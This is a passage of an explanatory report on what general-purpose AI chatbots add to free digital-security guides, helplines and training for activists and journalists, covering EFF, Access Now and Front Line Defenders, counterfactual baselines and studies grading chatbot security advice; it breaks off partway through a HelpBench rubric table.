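# What AI chatbots add to free digital-security guides for people at risk

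## The free guides, helplines and training that already exist

Digital security means keeping intruders out of phones, computers, accounts and messages. Most people need protection from thieves. Activists, journalists and human rights defenders (people who work peacefully for the rights of others) also need protection from police forces, intelligence agencies and the spyware companies that sell to them. Few people in these groups can pay a consultant, and commercial firms suit them badly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights non-profit, points out in *Operations Security (OPSEC) Trainings* (2025) that such firms design their services to protect corporate infrastructure.

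Non-profit organisations offer at-risk users three forms of free help: guides, helplines and training. At-risk users are people whom attackers are more likely than usual to target, or whom an attack would hurt badly, because of who they are or what they do. Anyone can read the guides online, and they give every reader the same advice. Helplines are staffed by human specialists who answer requests from at-risk users. Training brings a teacher and a group together, in person or on a call, and often continues as private consultation.

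### Four terms

Nearly all of this help starts with a threat model, an account of who might attack a person, how, and what the person most needs to protect. Because nobody can guard against every trick and every adversary, as EFF acknowledges in its glossary entry *Threat model*, a person has to choose what to guard against. An organiser whose former husband knows her passwords should change them and log out her old devices. If she expects a police raid, encrypting her laptop and agreeing on someone to phone matter more.

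With end-to-end encryption, the sender's device scrambles a message and only the recipient's device can unscramble it. The company that carries the message cannot read it, so it cannot hand the contents to the police, though it may still know who wrote to whom and when.

A VPN (virtual private network) sends a device's internet traffic through an encrypted link to a server somewhere else. The local internet provider then sees a connection to that server and little more, which is why people use VPNs to reach blocked sites. But the VPN company can see which sites its customers visit, so they have to trust it. Tor, a free network with its own browser, avoids putting that trust in one company by passing traffic through a chain of volunteer-run relays, usually three. No single relay can link a user to the site they are visiting. Tor is slower than an ordinary connection, and some sites block it.

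These tools do little for a phone that somebody else already controls. Mohammed Al-Maskati, director of the helpline at the digital-rights organisation Access Now, made this point to the journalist Morgan Kriesel in May 2026 (*Access Now’s Mohammed Al-Maskati on protecting activists, journalists, researchers, and civil society*). He considers Signal, an end-to-end encrypted messenger, the most secure app available, but spyware on the phone exposes everything in it, as does giving the police the password.

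### Guides

EFF launched Surveillance Self-Defense, probably the best-known guide, in 2009 to teach Americans about the law and technology of communications surveillance. The same year, after Iran's contested election and the protests that followed, it published an offshoot for activists under repressive regimes, Surveillance Self-Defense International. EFF said it wrote a second guide because the best ways to protect privacy differ greatly between the United States and authoritarian countries. The international edition was also for people outside those countries who wanted to help. Many had asked people in EFF's field how to set up proxies or Tor relays so that Iranians could reach the open web.

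EFF later rebuilt the guide for readers everywhere, with money from the Ford Foundation and after consulting experts and activists in several parts of the world. The new version was published in English, Spanish and Arabic, with a starter pack for beginners, tutorials for particular encryption programs, and sections for readers such as human rights activists and journalism students. In EFF's announcement, Danny O'Brien, then its international director, said readers should first work out whom they had to worry about, such as an authoritarian government, an ex-spouse or an employer. This is called threat modelling, and it has remained central to the guide.

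EFF's *Surveillance Self-Defense* site now has four parts. The "basics" explain how online surveillance works, the "tool guides" explain how to install and set up the applications EFF recommends, and a "further learning" section goes deeper. The fourth part, "security scenarios", offers guided tours for particular readers, including human rights defenders, protesters, journalists on the move, journalism students, academic researchers, LGBTQ youth and people who work in or need abortion care. These scenarios are the closest a guide comes to tailoring advice to one person, but they don't come very close. For example, a gay reporter who covers protests in Kampala fits at least three of these groups and has to combine the advice alone.

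In its review of 2025, EFF reports many updates to its guides. Staff reviewed and shortened four guides to encryption. They wrote three new guides, which cover iPhone privacy settings, Android privacy settings, and finding and removing personal data that is already online. They merged three guides to encrypting a computer's disk into one, and three guides to the Tor browser on desktop computers into another. They made a small change to the VPN guide to cover TunnelVision, a security flaw affecting VPNs, and updated the password-manager guide to cover new features and new independent audits. EFF also worked on translations throughout the year.

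The same review shows how quickly these guides can go out of date. The phone guides needed a handful of updates in their first year as Apple and Google changed their software, and EFF already expected to revisit its Signal, WhatsApp and disk-encryption guides early in 2026. By contrast, its guide to secure deletion (erasing files so that nobody can recover them) had gone years without an update. EFF says that not much had changed in that field, so the gap probably did less harm than it might seem. Its main revision moved the advice on solid-state drives, the kind in most newer computers, to the top of the page.

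Some pages go out of date faster than others. EFF's *Your Security Plan*, which teaches threat modelling, has a review date of 27 October 2023, but a method for thinking about adversaries stays useful for a long time. Directions through a phone's settings menu can be wrong after the next system update, and readers whose menu doesn't match the guide may not know whether the guide is out of date or their phone is unusual.

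EFF also gives advice in person, which lets it test its guide against real situations and update it when necessary. In 2025 its staff consulted with an estimated 66 groups, many working on abortion access, transgender rights or climate justice, and at least 2,000 people attended the sessions.

Security in a Box, like Surveillance Self-Defense, is free and online. It began as joint work by Front Line Defenders, an organisation that protects human rights defenders, and the Tactical Technology Collective. According to Front Line Defenders' *Annual Report 2025*, recent additions include a search engine, a feed that alerts readers to updates, and a section on assessing needs and threats before choosing tools. Access Now contributes to the Digital First Aid Kit, which is for emergencies such as a hijacked social media account, a website under attack or an infected computer. Access Now's page for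 the *Digital Security Helpline* also links to guides on travel to high-risk countries and on "self-doxing", which means searching for oneself online to see what a stranger could find.

Some guides are for narrower audiences than these. Access Now's *Digital Security* page has one for LGBTQ+ activists in Africa, one in Arabic for activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and one for protesters in Georgia, written with the regional group CyberHUB-AM. Existing advice is therefore already tailored to some groups outside the West, but everyone who reads a given guide gets the same text.

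Guides are limited because the reader has to make the diagnosis. Someone who does not know that a danger exists will not look it up, someone who misreads a step gets no correction, and nobody examines the phone. Some of the work also has to be done by a group, and a guide can only recommend it. In its handout *Security Planning Threat Modeling* (2025), EFF stresses that one person's security overlaps with that of the people around them, and it warns of the "insider threat", a trusted contact who betrays the group. It advises people to discuss this with others who share their concerns and to agree on what information they will trust each other with.

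### Helplines

A helpline adds a specialist who reads the request and writes back. Al-Maskati told Kriesel that Access Now's helpline is the only global one for digital security that runs around the clock. It is free and offers support in ten languages: English, Spanish, French, German, Portuguese, Russian, Tagalog, Arabic, Italian and Ukrainian. It promises to respond to every request within two hours. The service is only for activists and civil society groups, media organisations, journalists, bloggers and human rights defenders, and staff check that new users qualify before helping them. Access Now advises people outside civil society who have received a spyware warning from Apple to follow Apple's instructions or find other specialists.

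The two hours cover only the first reply. Al-Maskati described the full process in *Featuring*, an interview published by the VPN company Surfshark. Staff first write back to gather details. They then verify that the requester belongs to civil society and that the helpline can provide what the case needs. Finally, they work with the person to design a solution that suits their needs, capacities and technical knowledge. Al-Maskati told Kriesel that preventive work sometimes takes six or seven months, because staff want to understand the threat model and the available resources before they recommend anything.

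Demand for Access Now's Digital Security Helpline has grown a great deal. In *Visualizing the Digital Security Helpline’s recent impact* (2024), Access Now counted 10,000 requests between 2014 and 2021, about 1,250 a year, and 3,709 in 2023. Al-Maskati told Surfshark that the helpline received more than 4,000 in 2024. If requests have stayed near the 2024 level, its team of about 25 receives roughly 160 a year per person, and some members spend their time on long investigations. Since then, funding cuts have closed other help desks and sent more cases to the helpline.

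Access Now classes 82% of its helpline's 2023 cases as reactive, meaning that they concerned an incident or an emergency. The other 18% came from people who wanted to prepare. Most requests, then, come from people with a particular problem on a particular device or account, and for many of them general advice on good habits comes too late.

Much of what the staff do for them is practical help rather than advice. They respond when somebody has taken over an account, and they help to secure the accounts of people who have been arrested. They supply VPNs, web hosting and anti-malware services to organisations that have lost their own. They also support websites under attack, assess the security of whole organisations, and hold drop-in clinics at conferences. When another group is better placed to help, they refer the person there.

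The most specialised service is forensics, the search of a device for traces of spyware. It often begins with an alert from Apple, which notifies users it believes have been targeted with mercenary spyware. Companies such as NSO Group sell this expensive spyware, often only to governments. The alert does not establish that the attack succeeded or who was behind it. In *Apple threat notifications and spyware*, Access Now compares it to a fire alarm, because somebody still has to call for help.

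As Access Now describes an investigation, investigators first preserve the evidence, because a phone that stays on keeps overwriting its own data. They then search system files, logs and the history of running processes for traces of infection, while trying to see as few private photos and messages as they can. If they find something, they compare its date with events in the owner's life, such as a journey, a sensitive conversation or a strange message. They may also ask a peer organisation to analyse the evidence independently. An owner who acts alone can easily spoil the investigation. The natural impulse is to wipe the phone, but Access Now advises against it because wiping will not necessarily stop a new infection, whereas a backup may preserve the evidence.

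A search for spyware that finds nothing does not prove that a phone is clean, and careful investigators rarely promise that it is. Makers of the leading spyware test their products against popular detection tools before selling them. This is a reason to doubt any quick verdict on a suspect phone, whether it comes from a scanning app or from someone who cannot see the system files.

Two recent cases show the difference between protecting oneself and finding out what happened. In 2023 and 2024 attackers targeted the Egyptian journalists Mostafa Al-A'sar and Ahmed Eltantawy with messages that imitated real people and services. Al-A'sar typed his Apple credentials into a fake page, but went no further because he had two-factor authentication, a safeguard every guide recommends, which requires a second proof of identity at login. It notified him that somebody was trying to sign in from a distant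 part of Egypt. Eltantawy was not fooled by the messages. The attack had therefore already failed when the two contacted the helpline. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Middle East Hack-for-Hire Operation Traced to South Asian APT Group*, helpline staff then found Android spyware connected to the same campaign and brought in the security company Lookout, whose researchers judged the campaign most likely a hack-for-hire operation with ties to a known espionage group.

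In the second case, Barrueto, Bennani and colleagues reported on 1 December 2026, in *New Windows malware targets Azerbaijani civil society*, that attackers had sent previously unknown spyware to relatives and colleagues of imprisoned Azerbaijani dissidents. Access Now investigated with FixProject and the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. A guide could have taught the recipients to distrust unexpected files, but it could not have described this malware before anyone had published a description.

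Other helplines handle different kinds of problems, so their case numbers can't be meaningfully added together. Front Line Defenders has a 24-hour hotline for human rights defenders in any kind of danger. In Pakistan, the Digital Rights Foundation runs its own Digital Security Helpline, unconnected to Access Now's. It received 3,012 new complaints in 2025, mostly about online harassment, according to the foundation's *Rise in cases involving minors flags urgent child online safety crisis* (2026). Open Briefing's *Our impact in 2025* reports 774 calls for assistance from activists and community groups, six times as many as five years earlier. Many of those cases involve a mix of physical, digital and psychological harm.

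### Training

Front Line Defenders is an international organisation with 83 staff in Dublin, in Brussels and in 32 other countries. Besides teaching, it gives protection grants, issues urgent appeals for people in prison, and lobbies governments and the United Nations. In 2025 it supported 2,572 human rights defenders and 581 organisations in 151 countries. Those totals cover all of this work, so they include people who received money to leave the country for three months and people whose release it campaigned for.

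Front Line Defenders counts 658 defenders and 189 organisations under digital protection, about a quarter of the 2,572 individuals and a third of the 581 organisations. Most of them received direct help rather than training. Of the 658 people, 445 received consultations, assessments, mentoring or other direct assistance, 155 attended a digital protection training, and 58 took part in online meetings. All but four of the 189 organisations also came for direct support. So the typical client talks with an adviser about their own situation, which is the form of help that a chatbot most resembles.

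Training often covers more than digital security. In February 2025, Front Line Defenders held two trainings in Zimbabwe with the human rights association ZimRights and a local counselling organisation, for 41 defenders in all. Participants worked on assessing physical risk, digital security, advocacy and coping with stress. The facilitators used English and Shona, drew on real cases from Zimbabwe and elsewhere, and adapted the curriculum to local conditions. The mix of topics makes sense because defenders also face physical threats, which a good password only partly addresses. The violations that defenders in the digital programme most often reported included online and phone surveillance, confiscated devices, and raids on homes and offices.

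Front Line Defenders also gives grants for equipment. One grant of €1,500 went to a women's and children's rights organisation in a conflict-affected region of Indonesia. It paid for office cameras, secure phones, VPN subscriptions, hardware login keys and bags that block a phone's radio signals. About 14% of the year's 1,331 protection grants included equipment or digital security.

Front Line Defenders reports that 95% of defenders were still applying what its digital protection staff had recommended. This is encouraging, but the defenders were answering an organisation that had just helped them, there was no comparison group, and the figure doesn't measure whether they avoided attacks. Unlike a written page, a trainer can see that somebody has not understood and try again.

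Training is hard to scale because a trainer has to travel or find a safe channel, and a workshop has limited places. One remedy is to train more trainers. Front Line Defenders trained 31 in Kenya and Ghana in 2025, and 11 of its trainees went on to support others. Freedom of the Press Foundation reports training 3,335 journalists in digital security (*2025 by the numbers*). DefendDefenders (2025), which works across Africa, held 16 trainings in digital and physical security for more than 227 participants and assessed the risks of 23 media houses and organisations. These efforts are substantial, but each session reaches only the people who attend, and the software they learned on keeps changing afterwards.

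People with a security problem can already read Surveillance Self-Defense, write to Access Now or find a trainer. They can now also ask a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Claude, which will usually answer within seconds, at any hour, without checking who is writing. The answer may leave them safer, no better off or worse off, and a police officer looking for them can use the same chatbot. Sometimes the chatbot will decline to answer, and then it matters whether a free guide answers the question instead.

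## What people would do without the chatbot

How much a chatbot's answer helps depends on what the person would have done without it. An organiser and her friend each ask ChatGPT how to secure their phones before a march, and they get the same answer. The organiser might otherwise have read Surveillance Self-Defense and changed the same settings that evening, in which case the chatbot saved her an hour. Her friend might otherwise have done nothing, in which case all of her extra protection came from the chatbot.

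The counterfactual baseline is what would have happened to a person if the chatbot had not answered. The marginal value of the answer is Y₁ − Y₀, where Y₁ is how safe the person ends up with the answer and Y₀ is how safe she would have been without it. The value is negative if the answer left her less safe, either because it was wrong or because it kept her from something better. Safety here refers to what happens to her accounts, devices and contacts, regardless of how much she liked the answer.

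Nobody can observe the same person's outcome both with and without the chatbot, so researchers can only estimate its marginal value by comparing groups. The baseline is what the person would have done without the chatbot, which may be far from the best option available. If a journalist has never heard of Access Now's helpline, for example, her baseline doesn't include it.

"Without the chatbot" is also ambiguous, since it can mean without one particular chatbot or without any. If ChatGPT declines to answer, the user can try Claude or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machine. A company that wants to know what users lose when its chatbot refuses should therefore include rival chatbots in the baseline. The rest of this section leaves all chatbots out of the baseline, because the question here is what chatbots as a whole add to the free guides.

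### Four meanings of "already public"

A chatbot can add protection even when the advice is already public, because advice protects people only if they find it, understand it and act on it correctly. Some people drop out at each step. If 40% of people find a public guide and half of those act on it correctly, the guide protects 20% of people.

People don't always go through these steps in order. Someone whose cousin sets up her phone is protected without having found or understood a guide. The steps describe how a guide works, so a full account of the baseline also has to include help from family and friends.

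### Advice that exists

Many general precautions are already published online. Redmiles, Warford and colleagues (2020) catalogued them in *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web*. They asked 50 people what they would type into a search engine to learn about digital security, and in September 2017 they collected the top 20 Google results for 110 of those queries. They added pages from websites recommended by ten security researchers, IT staff and librarians. They found 374 different precautions, from using a password manager to changing one's username regularly. The US government alone offered 205 pieces of advice. EFF and projects sponsored by Tactical Tech, which helped create Security in a Box, supplied 21% of the documents, so the findings cover guides for activists as well as tips for shoppers.

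Less guidance is available where advice has to be specific. *A Transcontinental Analysis of Account Remediation Protocols of Popular Websites* (2023) examined the advice popular websites give users on recovering a compromised account. It looked for 31 items of advice and found about half of them, ranging from 45% for one group of African countries to 51% for groups in Asia and Europe. The missing advice is a bigger problem than the small gap between continents, and it affects users everywhere.

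Some questions are too specific for any guide. Thomas, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Help Seeking for Digital Privacy, Safety, and Security on Reddit*, used a language model to search five years of posts on Reddit, a discussion site where strangers answer each other's questions. They found 4 million requests for help with privacy, safety or security, and about 93% of a sample they checked by hand were genuine. One person asked whether running a private Tor bridge, an unlisted entry point to the Tor network, would protect against a government that compares the timing of traffic. They also wondered whether always entering by the same bridge would make a user easier to identify. Most guides recommend Tor without covering this kind of detail. Thomas and colleagues argue that people bring such questions to Reddit because guides, written for large audiences, leave them out.

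### Finding it

A search on digital security brings up many documents that are of no use. In a study by Redmiles and colleagues, reviewers confirmed that 1,264 documents were mainly about online security, privacy or safety. Just over half of these were either advertisements for security products (229) or documents with nothing a reader could act on (421), such as news reports and help pages for particular software.

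Readers who find advice must then choose which of it to follow. Redmiles and colleagues asked 41 security professionals to rate the 374 items of advice. They also asked 1,586 people, who roughly matched the US population, to rate how hard the items would be to follow and how readable the documents were. The professionals considered 89% of the items useful and placed 118 among the top five things they would recommend. The other group placed 146 among the top three things they should attempt.

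The design probably inflates these numbers. Each professional rated about 38 items on average, in batches of ten, and only three professionals rated any given item. A person who has not seen the whole list can easily call a middling item a top priority. However, the users' priorities also had little or no correlation with the professionals', which is harder to explain by the batches. The professionals were not always up to date either. They rated it harmful to change a password only after it is compromised, although the US standards agency recommended that by then.

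A further difficulty for at-risk users is that the professionals were judging what would help a typical person. Their median estimates were that encrypting a hard drive would cut such a person's risk by 5% and covering the camera would cut it by 30%. An activist who expects the police to take her laptop should rank encryption above covering the camera. Even a short, well-ordered list for the general public could therefore mislead her, and specialists do not always agree on a better one. In *There's so much responsibility on users right now*, Wei, Consolvo and colleagues (2023) asked experts how people can stay safer from online hate and harassment, and found that they often disagreed about which threats and advice to put first.

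Guides written for protesters narrow the choice of advice, but they also fail to reach many of the people they are for. During the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, Maia Boyd, Blase Ur and others collected 41 safety guides that organisations were handing out and sorted the digital advice into 13 classes. According to the University of Chicago's *Safety Guidelines for BLM Activists*, they then asked 167 protesters whether they had heard of each piece of advice and whether they followed it. Most knew that they should choose a strong passcode, and said they had one. But although such guides were circulating widely at the time, many had never heard that they should use end-to-end encrypted messengers or turn off fingerprint and face unlocking, which the researchers considered key advice.

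Others have to work out the same advice for themselves. *Information Security in Small-Scale Protests* (2026), a study of Ugandans who protest against the East African Crude Oil Pipeline, traces their precautions to their own experiences of compromise. One avoided fingerprint and face unlocking because kidnappers could use the protester's body to open the phone. Another changed phones often, believing that this made it hard for the security forces to follow. Changing phones may help against spyware on the old handset, but it helps much less if the owner moves the same SIM card and accounts to the new one. People who devise their own defences can get some right and others wrong, and they have nobody to point out the mistakes.

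People who ask someone for help instead of reading a guide still have to find the right place to ask. The requests that Thomas and colleagues collected were scattered over 5,425 Reddit communities, and the ten busiest received 17% of them. About 70% went to communities where no more than a quarter of the posts concerned digital security, so the people reading them had often gathered to discuss something else. Thomas and colleagues suggest that there are so many requests because people can't find guides, can't manage them or don't find them helpful. That is plausible, but the number of requests cannot show which of these reasons applies, or whether people had looked for a guide first.

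### Understanding it

Much security advice is hard to read. In an earlier paper, *First steps toward measuring the readability of security advice*, Redmiles and another team scored 1,878 documents with a standard readability formula. Fewer than a quarter were as easy to read as *Reader's Digest*, a magazine for a general audience. The advice was about as readable as Wikipedia and less readable than health advice.

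Formulas like this one do not measure whether anybody has understood the text. In their 2020 study, Redmiles and colleagues also used Cloze tests, in which readers fill in words removed from a passage. A score below 50% means that most readers struggled. Documents from Apple averaged 41.7% and those from Google 45.1%, which matters because these two companies make the software on nearly all phones. Documents from EFF and the Tactical Tech projects also scored in the low range, while advice from children's charities was among the clearest. The texts date from 2017, and EFF has since rewritten and shortened several guides, so its current pages may well score better. But the test readers lived in the United States, and someone reading in a second language would probably find the same pages harder.

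People can also read every word and still misunderstand what a tool does. The messaging app Telegram offers end-to-end encryption only in "secret chats" between two people, which users have to switch on. But protesters in Hong Kong believed they could turn it on for group chats, according to *Collective Information Security in Large-Scale Urban Protests* (2021). They also relied on deleting messages from the phone of anyone the police arrested. This protected them less than they thought, because it works only while the seized phone keeps receiving and carrying out deletion requests, and police who know about the tactic have every reason to prevent that.

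Activists in Britain held the same belief about Telegram. *On the Virtues of Information Security in the UK Climate Movement* (Brough, Jensen and Albrecht, 2025) reports fieldwork from May to July 2023. One researcher attended protests, meetings and a training session, eight settings in all, and the team interviewed 15 activists. Many of those interviewed thought that Telegram encrypted messages end to end by default. At a meeting of about 250 people, an organiser who was respected for reasons other than technical knowledge recommended Telegram for secure communication, and people downloaded it, some of them reluctantly. In another group, members interested in technology gave better advice, to use Signal, and won people over in much the same way. One member told the researchers, "I don't really know why Signal is more secure than WhatsApp". People can follow good advice without understanding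 it, but they then depend on having trusted the right person.

People need to understand their own situation as well as the advice. Thomas and colleagues read 250 of the Reddit requests closely. In 66% of them, the writer wanted to understand what was happening, why, or whether it was safe. In 40% the writer wanted guidance on what to do, and in 19% reassurance or a chance to vent. Many wanted more than one of these. One user had changed the password on a hacked gaming account, logged out every other device and set up two-factor authentication, but the intruder was still getting in. This person had already done what an account-security guide recommends and still needed an explanation, perhaps malware on the computer, which a list of good habits doesn't provide.

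Most Reddit users are not activists. They tend to be young and American, and scams were the most common subject of their requests, at 29%. But the finding fits what is known about activists' needs. Most people who write to Access Now's helpline are already dealing with an incident, and they usually have to find out what happened before choosing a remedy.

### Acting on it correctly

Most studies of security advice rely on what people say they do or think they could do. People are fairly optimistic about what they could do. In a study by Redmiles and colleagues, users rated 374 pieces of advice on how confident they were about following them, and on how time-consuming, disruptive and difficult that would be. Only 49 received the worst rating on at least one of these four measures.

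In *Am I Just Dumb?*, Van Harten, Hernández Gañán and colleagues (2026) watched 28 participants in the Netherlands try to follow security advice drawn from national campaigns. The advice came on two cards and covered changing default passwords and checking for updates. Each participant tried to follow both cards on three of six best-selling home devices, among them a camera, a printer and a smart plug. They had roughly ten minutes per task and could use the apps, the manuals and the web. The researchers warned them at the start that some settings might not apply or might be impossible to find.

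Participants made 84 attempts to change a default password. In 33, they found no password setting. In 50, they found the password for their online account with the manufacturer, which does not control access to the device itself, and in 49 of those they concluded that the job was done. Only one attempt led to a password on the device. The researchers had checked all six devices beforehand and found no default password of the kind the card described. The right conclusion was therefore probably that the advice did not apply, but no participant reached it. Updating went somewhat better, but participants established whether the device was up to date in fewer than half the attempts, although all six devices had a way to check. Participants tended to blame themselves when they had trouble.

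The participants were consumers with household gadgets in a laboratory, asked to show what they would do without confirming any change. An activist has more at stake and might persist longer, and phone makers document their settings better than smart plug makers do. But a protester could easily make the same mistake. If she sets a login password and believes that she has encrypted her laptop, she may carry files she would otherwise have left at home. A guide used without a chatbot can therefore also leave its reader worse off, so the baseline may not be free of harm.

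A chatbot can help here by asking which camera the person owns and explaining that the advice does not apply, which a printed card cannot do. But it can also describe a menu that does not exist. The next section, on accuracy, covers how often each happens.

Other people know what to do and still don't do it. One group in the British study, which had no formal leaders, agreed at a meeting to move from WhatsApp to Signal, but only some members did. Later the group agreed to move to Slack, a workplace messaging service, and again many didn't. Organisers had to post the same information on three apps, which exhausted them and overwhelmed everyone else. Members also often brought phones to protests after talking of leaving them at home, because they were using them to get news of arrests and changes of location.

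Some people had reasons to avoid Signal, even though it was the safer tool. Brough and colleagues spoke to an activist who worried that police would treat having Signal on a phone as a sign of guilt. Another activist, who had recently been arrested, believed that not having it had helped show they had no ties to certain groups. Both might have made the same choice even if they fully understood the encryption.

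Cost, family pressure and unreliable phone networks also make it harder for people to protect themselves. For *I Wonder if These Warnings Are Accurate*, Munyendo, Rivera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 70 "local experts" in Brazil, China, Ghana, India, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan and Türkiye. These were cybercafe operators, phone repairers, teachers and others who help people in their communities with technology. One expert in Ghana said many people know that software updates are important but skip them because of the cost of data. In Pakistan, a wife who locks her phone may have to explain to her husband's family what she is hiding. Two-factor codes fail to arrive when the phone network is down. The researchers interviewed between five and ten experts in each country and relied on them to describe other people's experiences, so the study identifies obstacles but doesn't measure how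 common they are.

A better explanation helps someone who can't find the right setting, but it doesn't help someone in Ghana who can't afford data, or someone who needs a whole group to move to Signal. This limits what any source of advice can add, whether it is a chatbot, a guide or a trainer. Advice can add least where the protection depends on other people.

### The baseline differs between people

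Without a chatbot, some people would use a guide. These people are likely to read English or another language with good guides, to know that they are at risk, and to have heard of EFF or Front Line Defenders. If they would have followed the guide correctly, a chatbot can at most save them time and tailor the advice somewhat to their case.

Many more would search the web or ask somebody. The local experts in Munyendo and colleagues' study relied heavily on online searches and social media, and one in Pakistan was sure that the internet cannot lie. People go to these experts for help at repair shops, cybercafes, libraries, churches and pharmacies, and parents increasingly ask their children. *Digital Security Perceptions and Practices Around the World*, a survey of 12,351 people in 12 countries by Herbert, Munyendo and colleagues, found that people outside the rich, Western democracies relied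 more on friends and family for security advice.

The quality of this help varies a lot. A repairer can hold the phone, see what is on it and fix it immediately, which neither a guide nor a chatbot in a browser can do. One repairer in Ghana went through a woman's phone with her after her boyfriend had read her messages, and found apps that she said she had not installed. But these local experts often recommend passwords that are easy to remember, because their customers forget strong ones, and some do the work for less educated customers without explaining it. Some of their advice suits the customer's life better than official advice would. But an easily guessed password is dangerous for an activist whom the police are watching, and a repairer who has seen everything on the phone may be dangerous too.

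A small number would go to a helpline such as Access Now's, which receives only a few thousand requests a year. These people matter more than their number suggests because they include many of those in most danger, and because without the chatbot they would get help from a specialist who follows the case to the end.

The rest would do nothing, some because they see no danger. A local expert in Brazil described people who don't mind when someone takes over their social media account and just open another. Others see the danger but think they can't do anything about it. Several experts felt this way about government surveillance, and one in China called it almost impossible to avoid. Any correct action that a chatbot prompts these people to take is a gain, but they have to ask it something first.

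Comparing a chatbot's users with at-risk users in general probably makes the chatbot look better than it is, because it gets credit for initiative its users already had. Someone who types a question about encryption has already noticed a problem and decided to act. Without the chatbot, that person would have been more likely than the average at-risk user to search, post a question or phone a friend. The people who would otherwise do the least are also the least likely to ask a chatbot.

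The baseline also changes over time. Requests for security help on Reddit peaked at 102,000 in January 2025 and had fallen to little more than 60,000 a month by the end of that year. Thomas and colleagues speculate that chatbots have taken some of the traffic, though they have no direct evidence. If they are right, many of today's chatbot users would otherwise ask strangers on Reddit. And if fewer experts answer questions there as a result, the baseline gets worse, and each chatbot answer appears to add more partly because chatbots have weakened the alternative.

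### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose 1,000 people are preparing for a protest. Without a chatbot, 400 find a guide they can read, and 200 of those act on it correctly. The other 800 do nothing useful and end up neither better nor worse off. With a chatbot, 480 people act correctly, but 80 follow a wrong answer and end up worse off than if they had done nothing. The remaining 440 either don't ask or don't act.

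If each harm cancels one benefit, the outcome with the chatbot is 480 − 80 = 400. Subtracting the baseline of 200 leaves a net gain of 200. Someone who ignored the baseline would report a benefit of 400, twice the true figure, while someone who reasoned that the guide was available to all 1,000 would report none.

The result depends on the alternative, as three variations on the example show. Each harm still cancels one benefit.

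| Situation | Act correctly without the chatbot | Act correctly with it | Worse off with it | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 200 | 480 | 80 | +200 |
| The government blocks the guide but not the chatbot | 0 | 480 | 80 | +400 |
| The government blocks the chatbot after people have come to rely on it | 200 | 120 | 20 | −100 |
| Everyone would otherwise have used a good helpline | 700 | 480 | 80 | −300 |

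If a chatbot were blocked from the beginning, its value would be zero, because people would go on using the guide. A block causes a loss when it comes after people have decided to rely on the chatbot. In the table, a quarter of the people get their answers before the block, with the same proportions of right and wrong answers as before. The others had planned to ask the chatbot the night before the protest, so they never looked for the guide, and now it is too late. A person who saves the guide to her phone in advance avoids this, whichever source she prefers.

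No existing helpline could take 1,000 new cases before a protest, so the last row is realistic only for a few people in the crowd. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 would have written to a helpline, and that 40 of them would then have acted correctly. If they ask the chatbot instead and do as well as everyone else, 24 act correctly and 4 end up worse off, for a net gain of 20, half of what the helpline would have achieved. The other 950 still gain 190 between them, so the total is a gain of 170, even though the group that may well be in the most danger has lost 20. A chatbot that answers and also refers these 50 to the helpline could avoid most of that loss, provided they follow the referral.

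The weakest part of the example is its assumption that one harm cancels one benefit. A wrong answer may expose a whole list of contacts, while the protection from a correct one may be against a search that never happens. If a harm counts as much as 3.5 benefits, the net gain in the original example falls to zero. If it counts as much as five, the chatbot leaves the group worse off by the equivalent of 120 benefits. The example also treats the guide as harmless, which is doubtful given Van Harten and colleagues' results. If 40 of the 200 people who read the guide but failed to follow it ended up worse off because of a false sense of safety, the baseline in the original example would drop to 160 and the chatbot's net gain would rise to 240.

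Replacing the invented numbers with real ones would require an experiment. Researchers could randomly assign at-risk users to a chatbot, a guide or whatever they would normally do, then inspect their phones rather than rely on their own accounts. Van Harten and colleagues have shown that watching people work through advice is feasible, at least with 28 participants and household devices. None of the studies described here compared a chatbot with the alternatives in this way, so they provide much more evidence about where people fail without a chatbot than about how many would succeed with one.

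## How accurate chatbot security advice is

EFF's staff review a guide before readers rely on it, and if they miss a mistake, they can correct the page for later readers. Nobody checks a chatbot's answer before the user reads it. The chatbot writes a new answer each time, so a mistake may reach only one person, who has no reason to report it.

Since 2023, researchers have asked chatbots security questions and graded the answers to measure how often the advice is wrong. The best models now answer most questions well, but some of their remaining mistakes could badly hurt an at-risk user. The studies don't establish whether that user would have done better with a guide.

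### Early results

In March 2023, Chen, Arunasalam and Celik asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard about 122 common misconceptions about security and privacy (*Can Large Language Models Provide Security & Privacy Advice?*, 2023). One was that websites using HTTPS are trustworthy. HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, but a criminal's website can use it too. The chatbots supported the misconceptions 21.3% of the time on average, and 32.6% when the researchers repeated or reworded the questions. When the researchers asked for sources, about two thirds of the web addresses ChatGPT gave were invalid.

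In *Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained*, Prakash, Lee and colleagues (2024) graded 900 answers from GPT-4, mostly to questions from the FAQ pages of government agencies, security companies and similar organisations. They judged 73% fully accurate and 68% thorough. GPT-4 did worst on step-by-step instructions, where only 57% of answers were thorough. The most common error across the three models they examined was wrong or incomplete directions through a menu. For example, Gemini directed Safari users to a "Preferences" item that the browser no longer had.

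The researchers used the published pages as their answer key. Anyone who had already found the right page therefore had a correct answer, so the study could not have found that a chatbot did better than the page. Its results are also too old to be much evidence about current chatbots, some of which can search the web for the latest version of a menu.

### How HelpBench marks an answer

The most careful recent test is *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark, or fixed set of questions for comparing models. It has 450 questions taken from Reddit posts written between 2021 and 2024, with 50 on each of nine topics, such as scams, harassment, hacked accounts and privacy tools. The researchers reworded every question to protect the person who had posted it and to make it sound like something people would type to a chatbot. Most of the researchers work at Google, and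 several had also worked on Thomas and colleagues' study of Reddit requests.

For each question, a researcher with more than ten years' experience in the field wrote a rubric listing what a good answer should include or avoid. Each item is worth one, two, three or five points. A second expert then checked the rubric, often after more research and long discussion. An answer's score is the points it earns divided by the points available.

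One person asked why a Tor bridge hides the use of Tor, when a government can ask the Tor Project for bridges as easily as anyone else. The rubric has five factual items:

| What the answer might say | Points |
|---|---|
| It is slow or difficult to compile a full list of bridges | 5 for saying it |
| Tools such as obfs4 and Snowflake disguise Tor traffic | 5 for saying it |
| Governments can obtain bridges and block them | 3 for saying it |
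| Governments can easily block all bridge connections | 3 for not saying it |
| Bridges do not conceal the use of Tor | 5 for not saying it |

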